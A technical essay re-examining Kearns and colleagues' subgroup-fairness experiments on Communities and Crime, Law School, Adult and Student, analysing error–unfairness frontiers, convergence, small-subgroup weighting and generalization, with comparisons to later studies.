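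The crime rate has a correlation of 0.63 with the black share of the population and −0.68 with the white share. A classifier that predicts crime well will therefore tend to label communities with many black residents as high-crime, whether or not it uses race directly.

Kearns and colleagues protect 18 attributes. In their first paper, they describe these as race statistics, including the racial makeup of the police force, and a few related columns, such as the share of residents who do not speak English well. Kim and colleagues also protect 18 attributes on this dataset, but they list four population shares, six per-capita incomes by race and eight columns on language and immigration, with nothing on the police. The columns on police makeup are blank for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities, so if Kearns and colleagues included them, the subgroups that depend on them are based mostly on filled-in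 values.

A community is labeled high-crime if its violent crime rate is in the top 30%, so always predicting "low crime" gives the baseline error of 0.30. This cut-off is a little under 0.3 on the repository's 0-to-1 scale. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) cites Kearns and colleagues for the label but puts the cut-off at 0.7, which leaves only 122 high-crime communities, or 6.1%. With that label the baseline error is 0.06, and no constraint of this kind could raise the error by more than six points. Errors on Communities and Crime are comparable only between studies that use the same cut-off.

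How much a false positive harms a low-crime community depends on what the police do with the label. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) considers police departments that use such predictions to allocate their units. If extra patrols are a burden, equal false positive rates spread the undeserved part of that burden evenly across different kinds of communities. But the paper's concern is that predictions might be much better for violent white communities than for violent nonwhite ones. Equal false positive rates don't limit that disparity, because it is among communities that truly have high crime.

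Fairness between communities also does not guarantee fairness between people. The audit counts every community once, whatever its population, so a wrongly labelled city weighs no more than a wrongly labelled small town. It counts a black resident of a mostly white suburb as part of a mostly white community. Even with a γ near zero, black and white residents could have quite different chances of living in a wrongly labelled community.

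### The price of each stretch

Multiplying γ by 1,994, the number of communities in the dataset, gives the number of false positives in the worst subgroup beyond what the overall rate would produce there. If the subgroup instead has too few false positives, the communities outside it have too many by the same number. Multiplying the error by 1,994 gives the number of misclassified communities.

| Classifier | Error | Communities mislabelled | γ | Excess false positives in the worst subgroup |
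|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.12 | 239 | 0.026 | 52 |
| Compromise | 0.16 | 319 | 0.005 | 10 |
| No unfairness found | 0.21 | 419 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "low crime" | 0.30 | 598 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows come from the companion study, where Kearns and colleagues report that γ fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. The third comes from their first paper, whose frontier runs from an error of 0.12 and a γ of 0.025 to an error of about 0.21 and no unfairness. The two papers may be reporting different runs. The companion study gives the range of errors on its own curve as "nearly 10%", which fits a total increase of nine points but would also fit a slightly larger one.

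Going from the first row to the second removes about 80% of the unfairness and adds four points of error. That is 0.19 points for each 0.001 of γ, or roughly two extra mistakes for every excess false positive removed. Removing the remaining 20% adds another five points, which is one point for each 0.001, or about ten mistakes for every excess false positive. These rates are rough because the errors are rounded to whole points, but removing the last 20% clearly adds several times as much error per unit of γ as removing the first 80%.

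Exact fairness requires at most 18 points of added error. The compromise adds 22% of that, and the end of the frontier adds half. The subgroup algorithm also does far better than random replacement, which would lower γ only to about 0.020 at an error of 0.16.

One reason to be careful with the low-γ end of the curve is that the auditor, whose weight is capped at 10, cannot enforce reductions in γ that add more than one percentage point of error per 0.001. The last stretch averages about that rate, so the final reductions probably exceed it. The game would then settle before γ reached zero, and the fairest points on the frontier would come from temporary fluctuations in the game. Kearns and colleagues saw no qualitative change with larger weights, but a run with a higher limit might still reach the same γ with less error.

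The other is how strict a requirement of exactly zero unfairness is when protected attributes are continuous. If a low-crime community has a unique combination of protected attributes, some subgroup boundary just includes it, and a slight shift of that boundary excludes it without changing which side any other community is on. If the subgroups before and after the shift both have exactly the overall false positive rate, the randomized classifier must label that community positive with probability equal to that rate. It must therefore label all such communities positive with the same probability.

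The simplest way to meet this demand is to make no false positives. A classifier with no false positives and an error of 0.21 misses 70% of the high-crime communities. The excess in any subgroup cannot be larger than the total number of false positives, so a classifier can lower γ just by rarely predicting high crime. Kearns and colleagues plot error against γ but not the overall false positive rate. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from spreading false positives more evenly and how much from making fewer of them, which are very different outcomes for a police department.

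### The marginal algorithm falls behind

The marginal algorithm starts from the same point because, without a fairness constraint, both methods minimize only error. As the constraint tightens, its models fall further behind the subgroup frontier. Reducing marginal unfairness also reduces subgroup unfairness, but by less than the subgroup algorithm does. Kearns and colleagues found that marginal unfairness can fall well below the unconstrained model's level with little or no increase in error.

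Some of the gap between the two methods on this dataset may come from the marginal algorithm's crude splits rather than from fairness gerrymandering, where unfairness is hidden in combinations of attributes. The marginal algorithm splits each attribute only at its mean, while the subgroup auditor can place its cut-off anywhere and pick out, say, the tenth of communities with the largest share of black residents. That group depends on a single attribute, yet a classifier could treat it badly while satisfying every constraint of the marginal algorithm. Running the marginal algorithm with several cut-offs per attribute would separate the two effects. This would require a few hundred constraints instead of 72, which the algorithm could handle.

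### A brute-force check on two attributes

The values of γ on the frontier are only lower bounds, because they come from the regression auditor. To check that auditor by brute force, Kearns and colleagues protected just two attributes, the white and black shares of the population, and set the allowed unfairness to zero. The algorithm still used its regression auditor, but after every round they also calculated the unfairness of 400 subgroups directly, one for each pair of weights on a grid. They plotted these values above the grid as a "discrimination surface", which would be flat at zero for a perfectly fair classifier.

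| Round | Largest unfairness on the grid | Excess false positives | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 56 | 61% of subgroups above 0.02 |
| 37 | – | – | Noticeably flatter |
| 1,301 | Below 0.0028 | Fewer than 6 | Almost flat |

Since 70% of communities are truly low-crime, a γ of 0.028 means the false positive rates inside and outside the subgroup differ by at least 16 percentage points.

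The tenfold reduction is good evidence that the regression auditor can guide the learner to a fairer classifier, at least with two attributes. If the auditor had kept missing the worst subgroups, the peaks in the surface would have remained.

However, the 400 subgroups divide the communities in fewer than 130 different ways, because doubling both weights leaves a subgroup unchanged and reversing both signs gives its complement, which has the same score. The rules also have no adjustable cut-off, since a community belongs to the subgroup whenever its weighted sum is at least zero. If the attributes were on the repository's scale of 0 to 1, any rule with two positive weights would include everyone and have no unfairness, and at most about half of the grid could exceed 0.02. Since 61% did, Kearns and colleagues must have shifted the attributes, presumably to give each a mean of zero. In that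 case, every boundary on the grid passes through the average community, and the search never isolates the communities with the largest black or white shares. The largest value on the grid is therefore also a lower bound, even for two attributes.

The run used the other 16 attributes as ordinary features, so neither the auditor nor the grid covered subgroups that involve them, such as those based on income or language. The models on the published frontier come from different runs, with all 18 attributes protected, and nobody checked those models by brute force.

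The starting values suggest that the regression auditor misses some unfairness. With 18 attributes it found an unfairness of 0.026 (0.025 in the first paper), while the grid search found 0.028 with only two. Every rule over two attributes is also a rule over 18, with zero weight on the rest, so the true value for 18 attributes cannot be lower than the value for two. If both numbers describe the same unconstrained classifier, as they appear to, the auditor understated the classifier's unfairness by at least 7%. This error is small, but it does not account for subgroups that neither search could find. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* has since reported better detection of the worst subgroup with a solver that searches for a global optimum, so a stronger audit of such models may now be practical.

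Kearns and colleagues write that the unconstrained classifier had a much higher false positive rate for communities with many white and relatively few black residents, which is puzzling. Given the correlations in the data, one would expect the opposite, because low-crime communities with a large black population look more like the high-crime ones. A reversed sign in the calculation would explain the discrepancy, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm or rule this out. The average signed unfairness is −0.0242 for rules that favour white and disfavour black population share, and 0.0247 for rules with the signs reversed. Since each of these rules has a near-complement in the other set, the two averages are effectively the same measurement. γ ignores the sign, so the frontier is the same either way, but the description is not a reliable guide to which communities the classifier harmed.

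### The path from round to round

In the runs with 18 protected attributes, Kearns and colleagues found considerable oscillation at first. Most error curves had flattened by round 6,000, and most runs had roughly converged by round 8,000. Runs with a larger allowed γ generally ended with a lower error, as expected, although a few were still out of order in late rounds.

The companion study plots error against unfairness round by round for four unfairness limits: 0.001, 0.005, 0.009 and 0.022. All four paths start at the unconstrained classifier. They coincide while unfairness is above the limit, because the auditor then gives the learner the same subgroups in each run. A path branches off when its unfairness first drops below its limit.

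Error jumps as soon as the auditor imposes the first penalties, and the path then makes a large loop instead of descending smoothly along the frontier. In some of these early rounds, error and unfairness both get worse. Under the three stricter limits, unfairness soon falls to the allowed value and stays near it for thousands of rounds, in what Kearns and colleagues call a "border war". Whenever unfairness is below the limit, the learner can reduce error, which pushes unfairness back up until the auditor imposes another penalty.

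With a limit of 0.022, only slightly below the starting value, the path branches off at the second step, and unfairness falls far below the limit. Error then declines slowly while unfairness climbs back to 0.022, and the run ends close to where it began. The rules of the game may explain this. One early penalty is enough to overshoot the limit, and after that the auditor applies no penalty. But the learner responds to the average of all past penalties, and the overshooting classifiers stay in the mixture, so the effect of the first few rounds fades only as later rounds outnumber them.

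As the theory predicts, the four paths end close to their limits, and those with looser limits end with less error. A fair comparison with other methods therefore needs runs long enough to reach these endpoints. In *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, La Cava and Moore (2020) found that even randomly generated models had better trade-offs than the subgroup algorithm on held-out data from this dataset, but they ran the subgroup algorithm for only 100 rounds.

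## Law School, Adult and Student: three frontiers of different shape

The other three datasets in the study describe people. Law School is used to predict who will pass the bar exam, Adult to predict who earns at least $50,000, and Student to predict how well secondary-school pupils do in a course (mathematics, according to algowatchPenn's code release).

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Columns after encoding | Protected attributes | Protected columns after encoding | Baseline error |
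|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 2,053 | 10 | 17 | 4 (race, income, age, gender) | 4 | 0.49 |
| Adult | 2,021 | 14 | 98 | 3 (age, race, gender) | 7 | 0.50 |
| Student | 396 | 30 | 43 | 5 (on age, gender, relationships, alcohol use) | 5 | 0.47 |

Kearns and colleagues replace each categorical feature, such as occupation, with one yes-or-no column per category, so both algorithms work with more columns than the dataset has features. The column counts come from La Cava and Moore, who reused Kearns and colleagues' cleaning code. Their Law School file has only 1,823 rows, so it may not be the exact file used for the published curves.

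Law School and Adult are small because Kearns and colleagues discarded most of the rows to balance the labels. *Fair Regression* (2019) gives the full sizes as 20,649 and 48,842, so the study used about 10% of Law School and 4% of Adult. They cut Adult far more than balancing required, since about a quarter of the people in the full file earn more than $50,000, and keeping all of them plus an equal number of others would have left more than 20,000 rows.

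Balancing changes γ as well as the error. A subgroup's score is proportional to the share of all people who are truly negative. On Law School, these are the people who fail the exam, and they make up about half of the balanced sample but only about 5% of the graduates in the original bar passage study. If a classifier's false positive rate in each subgroup stayed the same, its γ would be about ten times smaller on the full data. On Adult, where the true negatives are low earners, it would be about 1.5 times larger. Equal values of γ on the two balanced samples would therefore differ about fifteenfold on the full datasets.

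### Law School: a constant price for fairness

On Law School, the subgroup algorithm's frontier is close to a straight line, so each unit of unfairness removed adds about the same amount of error. On Communities and Crime, removing the last fifth of the unfairness added about five times as much error per unit as removing the rest, which gives a developer an obvious place to stop. Kearns and colleagues leave the choice of a point on the frontier to domain experts and stakeholders, but the shape of the Law School curve would not help them choose. The study's general claim that every dataset has appealing compromises fits Law School least well.

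A straight frontier also makes much of the training unnecessary, since a developer could match all of it by randomly mixing the two classifiers at its ends. The developer still has to find the classifier at the fair end, which is worth doing if it beats a constant label. Kearns and colleagues report that errors on their frontiers span nearly 10 points for Communities and Crime and less than 2 for Student, with the other two datasets in between. If the Law School curve gets close to zero unfairness within that range, it beats random replacement as long as the unconstrained classifier is more than about 61% accurate.

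On this dataset, the algorithm settled within thousands of rounds, and runs with a larger allowed γ generally ended with more unfairness and less error. In most runs, unfairness reached the allowed γ, as the theory predicts. The frontier's slope is therefore presumably gentler than the steepest slope that the auditor's weight of 10 can enforce.

The marginal algorithm's models lie very close to the subgroup frontier, even though their training does not account for combinations of protected attributes. The algorithm tracks only eight groups, two for each of the four protected attributes, and does not need to search for the worst subgroup. An analyst who knew in advance that a dataset would behave this way could use this simpler method and lose very little.

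### Adult: 180,000 rounds without settling

The Adult frontier is uneven. On some stretches unfairness falls steeply with almost no added error, while on others even a small reduction adds a lot. An ideal frontier is convex, so each further reduction of the same size would add at least as much error as the last. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the unevenness comes from poor convergence.

After about 180,000 rounds, the error was still swinging slowly up and down, and the measured unfairness was extremely noisy, especially for small allowed values of γ. The allowed γ also had no clear relationship to the error a run reached. A developer therefore could not choose a level of fairness and expect to get it, and would have to save the results of every round and pick a good one afterwards. A model picked from round 100,000 is a random draw from 100,000 linear classifiers.

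By round 100,000, one more round changes only a hundred-thousandth of the mixture, so the true unfairness can move by at most about 0.0000025. It can still swing slowly over thousands of rounds, but any visible jump from one round to the next must come from the regression auditor, which finds a bad subgroup in one round and misses it in another. With so many noisy values to select from, the fair end of the Adult frontier is probably too optimistic.

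On Adult, the marginal algorithm does considerably worse than the subgroup algorithm, although tightening its constraints does systematically lower subgroup unfairness. Later, *APFEx* (2025) also reported that training on intersections left less bias on Adult than a rival method trained on several single attributes, although the rival itself cut one measure of the gap from 0.469 to 0.048.

### Student: two points of error are eight pupils

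On Student, the subgroup algorithm brings measured unfairness to zero and adds about two points of error. The marginal algorithm gets measured unfairness no lower than 0.002 and adds more than three points. These are the only end points outside Communities and Crime for which Kearns and colleagues give numbers, and at first sight the subgroup algorithm does clearly better on both unfairness and error.

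With 396 rows, however, two percentage points of error amount to about eight pupils, and three points to about twelve. The difference in unfairness is smaller still. Multiplying 0.002 by 396 gives 0.8, so the worst subgroup under the best marginal model has less than one excess false positive. (Fractions are possible because the classifier is randomized.) Changing one pupil's label can move a subgroup's score by up to 0.0025, which is more than the difference between the two algorithms.

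Student is also the only dataset where marginal and subgroup unfairness seem unrelated. As the marginal algorithm's constraints tighten, marginal unfairness falls smoothly, while the subgroup unfairness of the same models goes up and down. This could be fairness gerrymandering, with errors shifting to combinations of protected attributes that the constraints do not cover. It could also be the effect of changed predictions for a few pupils. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, so I would not put much weight on Student as evidence that marginal training fails.

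### The four datasets side by side

Kearns and colleagues plot the starting unfairness of Law School, Adult and Student but do not give the values in the text. For Law School and Adult, the added error is known only from the range quoted above.

| Dataset | Starting γ | Added error at the fair end of the frontier | Shape of the frontier | Lower subgroup unfairness for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
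| Communities and Crime | 0.026 | About 9 points | Smooth and convex | Subgroup algorithm, by a growing margin |
| Law School | Not stated | Roughly 2 to 10 points | Nearly straight | Almost a tie |
| Adult | Not stated | Roughly 2 to 10 points | Uneven, with cheap and expensive stretches | Subgroup algorithm, by a wide margin |
| Student | Not stated | About 2 points (8 pupils) | Uneven, with several changes of slope | Subgroup algorithm, by less than one false positive at the fair end |

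The last two columns do not vary together, which leaves two questions: why the curves differ in shape and accuracy loss, and why marginal training is nearly enough on one dataset but not on the others.

### The number of protected attributes

Law School has the fewest features of the four datasets and only four protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues raise and reject the conjecture that marginal fairness is nearly enough whenever there are few protected attributes, because Adult has even fewer than Law School and a large gap between the algorithms.

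Their counterexample is somewhat weaker than it looks. Threshold rules work on encoded columns, and Adult has seven protected columns (presumably five for race and one each for age and gender) to Law School's four. By that count Adult has the richer class of subgroups, as the conjecture requires. The other datasets still conflict with the conjecture, though. Student has only one more protected column than Law School, yet marginal and subgroup unfairness diverge completely there, while they fall together on Communities and Crime, which has 18. Neither count puts the four datasets in the right order.

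Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, offer a better candidate, which is how the attributes depend on each other. They compare two groups by the logarithm of the ratio between their prediction rates, and do not weight by group size. Let $u_k(y)$ be the largest such value between any two groups defined by attribute $k$ alone, for prediction $y$, and let $u^*$ be the largest value between any two full combinations of attributes. Suppose the $d$ attributes are independent of one another in the whole population, and also among the people who receive any given prediction. Then

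$$u^* = \max_y \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k(y).$$

For example, if a classifier labels men positive 1.1 times as often as women, and blue people 1.1 times as often as green people, it labels blue men positive 1.21 times as often as green women. Gaps compound across attributes, but a classifier with no marginal gaps has no intersectional ones.

Independence in the population is not sufficient. In the example of the blue men and green women, race and gender are independent among the 800 people, but the classifier labels only blue men and green women positive, so the second condition fails as badly as possible. Whether a dataset is harmless therefore depends partly on the classifier.

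Molina and Loiseau cite the four-dataset study as evidence that marginal and intersectional unfairness can be equal, correlated or unrelated. They tested their own formula on about 2.5 million rows of 1990 US census data, using a random forest that predicted poverty, and measured unfairness across 12 sets of eight protected attributes. On average, the sum of marginal gaps was reasonably close to the true intersectional unfairness, although exact independence almost never holds in real data. Their guaranteed bounds were much looser.

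This might explain the contrast between Law School and Adult. Adult's features include marital status and whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a classifier that relies on them will make predictions that depend on gender and age jointly. Law School has few unprotected features, which gives a linear classifier less information to use. But this is a guess, because Molina and Loiseau did not calculate their measures of dependence for either dataset, and their experiments concern rates of positive predictions rather than rates of false positives.

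### Failed convergence

The frontiers are smooth on the datasets where the subgroup algorithm converged (Communities and Crime, and Law School) and uneven on those where it did not converge properly (Adult and Student).

Non-convergence is less useful for explaining the gap between the algorithms. On Adult, the subgroup algorithm easily outperforms the marginal one, even though failing to converge should have hurt its results. A converged run might widen the gap. The marginal algorithm may also have had optimization trouble on Adult, since it uses the same regression heuristic, but Kearns and colleagues report no convergence results for it.

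Solving a similar problem with different optimizers is one way to check whether poor convergence inflated the cost on Adult. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) did this in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, using Adult, Law School and a German credit dataset. They made every protected attribute binary, listed every group in the data defined by one or more of these attributes, and gave each group its own multiplier, which they updated by gradient steps. One version of their method trains a new weighted classifier in every round. The other estimates each person's probability of a positive label once and then changes only the decision rule.

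Both versions gave frontiers roughly equivalent to the one from the subgroup algorithm. They were also faster:

| Average training time (seconds) | Adult | German credit | Law School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup algorithm | 2,213.7 | 821.5 | 1,674.4 |
| New weighted classifier each round | 817.0 | 40.4 | 49.4 |
| Probabilities estimated once | 699.8 | 13.0 | 17.7 |

Yang and colleagues describe their methods as one to two orders of magnitude faster. This is true on Law School and German credit, but on Adult they are only about three times faster.

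If fictitious play had been missing much better classifiers on Adult, at least one of the alternatives should have found some. This is decent evidence that the trade-off is mostly real. It isn't conclusive, because Yang and colleagues equalized rates of positive predictions (demographic parity) and defined groups as combinations of binary attributes instead of threshold rules. The oscillation that Kearns and colleagues saw might be specific to false positive rates.

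### Sample size

Law School and Adult have nearly the same number of rows, so dataset size cannot explain why their frontiers differ in shape. It probably explains much of the shape of Student's frontier.

If a classifier has a long-run false positive rate of 20% for everyone, and a protected attribute splits people in half, chance alone typically gives that attribute an unfairness of about 0.007 on a sample the size of Student, which has about 200 truly negative pupils. That amounts to three false positives too many on one side. On samples the size of Law School or Adult, the figure is about 0.003. The worst subgroup out of a large class will show more unfairness than any single group fixed in advance. So part of the unfairness that the subgroup algorithm removes on Student would exist even if no group were at a systematic disadvantage, and relabelling a few pupils is enough to remove it.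 The small loss of accuracy on Student may therefore be a poor guide to the loss to expect for pupils in general.

The number of columns also matters because all the curves use the training data. A classifier that fitted every row perfectly would have zero error and zero unfairness, so removing unfairness would appear not to reduce accuracy. Linear rules are far from that point on Law School, which has more than 100 rows per column, while Student has nine. However, Communities and Crime has only 16 rows per column and loses the most accuracy of the four datasets, so a low ratio of rows to columns does not guarantee a small loss, at least when there are 18 protected attributes.

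Kearns and colleagues conjecture that richer classifiers would give more attractive curves, but those curves would be hard to interpret on samples this small. *Fair Regression* used random samples of 2,000 rows from both Adult and Law School, and tree ensembles overfitted the smaller datasets so heavily that the paper shows their results only on the full datasets.

### Was the comparison fair to the marginal algorithm?

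The comparison between the marginal and subgroup algorithms is unfair in some respects. It judges both by subgroup unfairness, which the marginal algorithm never tries to reduce. That is legitimate, since the question is whether marginal training is enough. But the same auditor trains the subgroup algorithm and measures subgroup unfairness, so any subgroup it tends to overlook is left out of both the training and the test. The selection of models is also uneven, because the marginal models come from runs with a different target and benefit less from audits that understate unfairness by chance.

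Kearns and colleagues gave the marginal algorithm groups split at the mean, which may have hurt it here as well as on Communities and Crime. On Student, such a split cannot separate the heaviest drinkers from moderate ones. On Adult, it affects only one protected attribute, age, because race and gender are already binary. If most of the classifier's false positives were among people in their fifties, for example, a constraint on everyone above the mean age would only partly correct the problem.

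The Law School results suggest that the effect need not be large. The dataset's age and income attributes could have been split just as coarsely, yet the marginal algorithm almost matched the other algorithm.

A few marginal models slightly beat the subgroup frontier, which proves that this frontier is not the best achievable. Merging the two sets of models would give a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by requiring subgroup fairness. The measured gap between the algorithms is harder to correct. Better optimization could improve either method, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

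La Cava and Moore's work with a quite different kind of learner gives some support to the study's main conclusion. They evolved populations of classifiers on the same four datasets, and one version of their search optimized marginal fairness as well as accuracy. When they audited subgroup unfairness on held-out data, the models from that version had no better trade-offs between accuracy and subgroup fairness than those from a standard version. They concluded that a marginal objective does not produce subgroup fairness by itself.

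## Small subgroups and unseen data: what near-zero unfairness leaves out

On Communities and Crime, four extra points of error bring γ down to just under 0.005. Since γ multiplies a gap in false positive rates by the mass of the subgroup that has the gap, the same value allows much larger gaps in smaller subgroups:

| Mass of the subgroup | Low-crime communities in it | Gap allowed by γ = 0.005 | Standard error of a 20% false positive rate |
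|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 199 | 5 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.02 | 40 | 25 points | 6.3 points |
| 0.01 | 20 | 50 points | 8.9 points |
| 0.005 or less | 10 or fewer | Any | 12.6 points or more |

In the last row, a classifier could label all ten low-crime communities high-crime, make no other false positives, and still meet the limit. On Student, which has only 396 rows, the limit does not protect a subgroup with two pupils whose true label is negative.

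### The statistical defence

Kearns and colleagues accept this deliberately because rates in tiny groups are noisy. In a subgroup of ten, one false positive moves the rate by ten points, and in a subgroup of one the rate is either 0 or 1. They point out that an existing definition of individual fairness amounts to equal rates for single individuals, but it requires assumptions about how the true labels arise. Weighting subgroups by size lets them avoid such assumptions.

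This defence justifies a looser limit for small subgroups, but not one as loose as γ provides. If a subgroup shrinks to a tenth of its size, the noise in its rate roughly triples, while the allowed gap grows tenfold. The allowed gap is less than two standard errors at a mass of 0.10 and more than five at 0.01. If somebody named a group of 20 communities in advance and found a 50-point gap, chance would be a poor explanation. (A search through very many subgroups will turn up some large gaps by luck.)

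The statistical defence also weakens as datasets grow. Mass is a share, so a fixed γ of 0.005 leaves out ten people in a dataset of 2,000 and 10,000 people in a dataset of two million. The standard error of a 20% rate among 10,000 people is 0.4 percentage points. A developer who relies on this defence should therefore lower γ as the data grow.

### A lower standard for smaller groups

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object on moral grounds. One of their conditions, "minimal justice", is that the standard of fairness must not be lower for some groups, such as those that have long faced discrimination, than for others. Under γ, a group one-tenth the size of another may have a gap ten times as large. Disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so the requirement may be weakest for the people it was meant to protect.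 A small share can also be a lot of people, since 0.5% of a country's 100 million adults is half a million.

Most groups are small when an audit combines many attributes. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combinations for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. If all the combinations were equally common, each would have a mass below 0.0004, and every classifier would pass an audit of only these groups at γ = 0.005. Linear threshold rules avoid this problem because they also pick out large groups, but they don't protect the small groups inside the large ones.

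Another of their conditions, "incentive compatibility", requires that a measure not look worse merely because somebody collected more data on a group, and that it not reward predictions the developer knows to be wrong. To illustrate the first requirement, they describe a model with an accuracy of 15% in one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the gap of 0.7 contributes 0.007. If the developer collects enough data to raise the group's share to 20%, the same gap contributes 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014), and a model that used to pass may now fail. The second requirement is also a problem for γ, because the subgroup algorithm's learner can sometimes lower its total cost by deliberately mislabelling people outside the disadvantaged subgroup.

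### The subsampling experiments

Himmelreich and colleagues tested the first part on ordinary classifiers. They used boosted decision trees and a collection of fairness datasets in lale, a Python library from IBM. For each group that made up at most 10% of a dataset, they multiplied the group's share of the rows by the gap between its accuracy and the overall accuracy.

To imitate a developer who gathers more data on one group, the researchers retrained the model on 10% of that group's rows, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, keeping all rows from everyone else each time. In a second version, they sampled the whole dataset at the same percentages. They present four datasets in detail: Adult, Bank (a marketing campaign), MEPS (a medical expenditure survey) and Titanic (passenger survival).

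| Dataset | Unfairness as the small group's rows increase | Unfairness as everybody's rows increase |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Rises for every group | Almost constant |
| Bank | Rises for every group | Tends to fall |
| MEPS | Rises, at least at first, for nearly every group | Tends to fall |
| Titanic | Rises, at least at first, for nearly every group | Tends to fall |

So the measure discourages a developer from collecting more data on a small group alone, but not from enlarging the whole dataset.

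The middle column rises mostly because the measure weights the accuracy gap by the group's share of the rows, and that share grows. For a group that ends up with 5% of the rows, going from a tenth of its rows to all of them multiplies its share by about 9.5. The measured unfairness would fall only if the accuracy gap shrank by about 90%, which extra rows are unlikely to achieve. The experiment also uses accuracy instead of false positive rates, and calculates it partly on rows the models trained on. It confirms that the weighting works as the formula implies, but it doesn't test classifiers trained with the subgroup algorithm.

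The incentive problem has a fairly simple answer, because the original definition treats a subgroup's mass as a probability in the population, not a count of the developer's rows. If an auditor takes each group's share from a census and reweights the rows to match, extra rows from a minority make the estimate of its rate more precise without changing its weight. Small groups are still held to a lower standard, though.

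Himmelreich and colleagues sketch two replacements that treat all groups alike. For a group of $n$ people with measured accuracy $m$, they calculate the interval

$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

The optimistic measure is the lowest upper end across all groups, and the pessimistic measure is the lowest lower end. Both measure whether every group gets good enough predictions, rather than equally good ones. The pessimistic measure holds every group to the same standard, but tiny groups make it almost useless as a target. On NLSY, a US survey dataset, a group with one member brings it down to −0.11, an impossible accuracy. A developer with little data on a group can hardly fail the optimistic measure. Some later training methods focus specifically on sparse subgroups instead.

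### A bound larger than the thing it bounds

Even for large subgroups, the frontiers describe only the rows used for training, and Kearns and colleagues left test-set frontiers for future work.

Their first paper does limit how far unfairness on a sample can differ from unfairness in the population. For a classifier $h$ and a subgroup $g$, let $u(g,h)$ be the gap times the mass. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over a random sample of $m$ rows, every classifier in a class $\mathcal{H}$ and every subgroup in $\mathcal{G}$ satisfy

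$$|u_{\text{sample}}(g,h) - u_{\text{population}}(g,h)| \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{(d_{\mathcal{H}} + d_{\mathcal{G}})\log m + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and further logarithmic factors. The numbers $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $d_{\mathcal{G}}$ are the VC dimensions of the classifier and subgroup classes. A class's VC dimension is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear threshold rules, it is the number of columns plus one. On Communities and Crime, it is 123 for the classifiers and 19 for the subgroups, or 142 in total.

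Without its constants and logarithms, the bound is √(142/1994), or about 0.27. This is ten times the unfairness of the unconstrained classifier and more than fifty times that of the compromise. It is larger than 0.175, the highest γ any classifier could have on this dataset, so it rules out nothing. The same calculation gives 0.11 for Law School, 0.23 for Adult and 0.36 for Student, where γ cannot exceed about 0.13. Only the Law School bound is below the maximum γ for its dataset, and restoring the factor of $\log m$ raises it to 0.29. Lowering the simplified bound for Communities and Crime to 0.005 would take 5.7 million communities, far more than the United States has.

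Kearns and colleagues expect real classifiers to generalize considerably better than the bound guarantees. They are probably right, because the bound must hold even for the least favourable population and for every classifier in the class at once, including those that fit the noise in the sample as closely as possible.

A rough calculation gives a more realistic figure. Suppose a classifier's true false positive rate is 10% in every subgroup, so that its true γ is zero. In a fresh sample of 1,994 communities, chance would typically give a single half-and-half split an unfairness of about 0.003. An auditor who can search all threshold rules over 18 attributes would find more, because the largest chance gap grows with roughly the square root of the number of attributes. The result is about 0.01. (It would be lower for a randomized classifier whose probabilities vary little from row to row.)

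An unfairness of 0.01 is far below 0.27 but twice the γ of the compromise. A perfectly fair classifier could easily show more unfairness on new communities than the compromise shows on its training data. Part of the measured improvement on Communities and Crime must therefore come from fitting those particular 1,994 rows, though how large a part would have to be tested empirically.

### The subgroup algorithm on test data

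La Cava and Moore measured the subgroup algorithm's trade-offs on unseen data. They randomly split each of the four datasets in half 50 times, trained on one half and audited on the other. Each method produced 100 models per split. In their example for Adult, only a fraction of those models were undominated on the test data, which they take as a sign that most had overfitted in error, unfairness or both. They suggest that the worst-treated subgroup may differ between the training and test halves.

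They compared methods by the area of the trade-off plot that each method's models dominate. On all four datasets, the subgroup algorithm dominated a smaller median area than both the randomly generated models and every version of their evolutionary search. The test was weak, though, partly because the runs stopped after 100 rounds.

The limits on γ were also a problem. La Cava and Moore used 100 values between 0.001 and 1 but do not give the spacing. If the values were evenly spaced, only three were below 0.026, the starting unfairness on Communities and Crime. With the other 97, the auditor would have found no violation and the algorithm would have returned the unconstrained classifier, which alone could explain why so few of its models were useful.

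The test halves are small, too. On the test half of Student, with a false positive rate of 20%, chance typically produces an unfairness of 0.01 for a single half-and-half split, which is five times the reported difference between the subgroup and marginal algorithms. A converged run on one of the larger datasets, with the discarded rows of Adult as a test set, would be much more informative.

### Ten groups in eight states

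Dentcheva and Tian (2026) studied a different constraint on a larger dataset in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*. They used ACSPublicCoverage, a dataset of US census survey responses in which the task is to predict who has public health insurance. In each of 100 runs, they trained on 20,000 Californians and tested on 5,000 other people from each of eight states, including California.

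They compared a plain linear support vector machine with several fairness methods built on it. One of these, the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues that the marginal algorithm is based on, used constraints to equalize true positive rates across listed groups. They measured inequality between the groups' rates with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all rates are equal.

| Groups | California, plain | California, reduction | All eight states, plain | All eight states, reduction |
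|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (sex) | 0.0148 | 0.0145 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 5 (race) | 0.0351 | 0.0287 | 0.0258 | 0.0276 |
| 10 (sex by race) | 0.0519 | 0.0502 | 0.0420 | 0.0481 |

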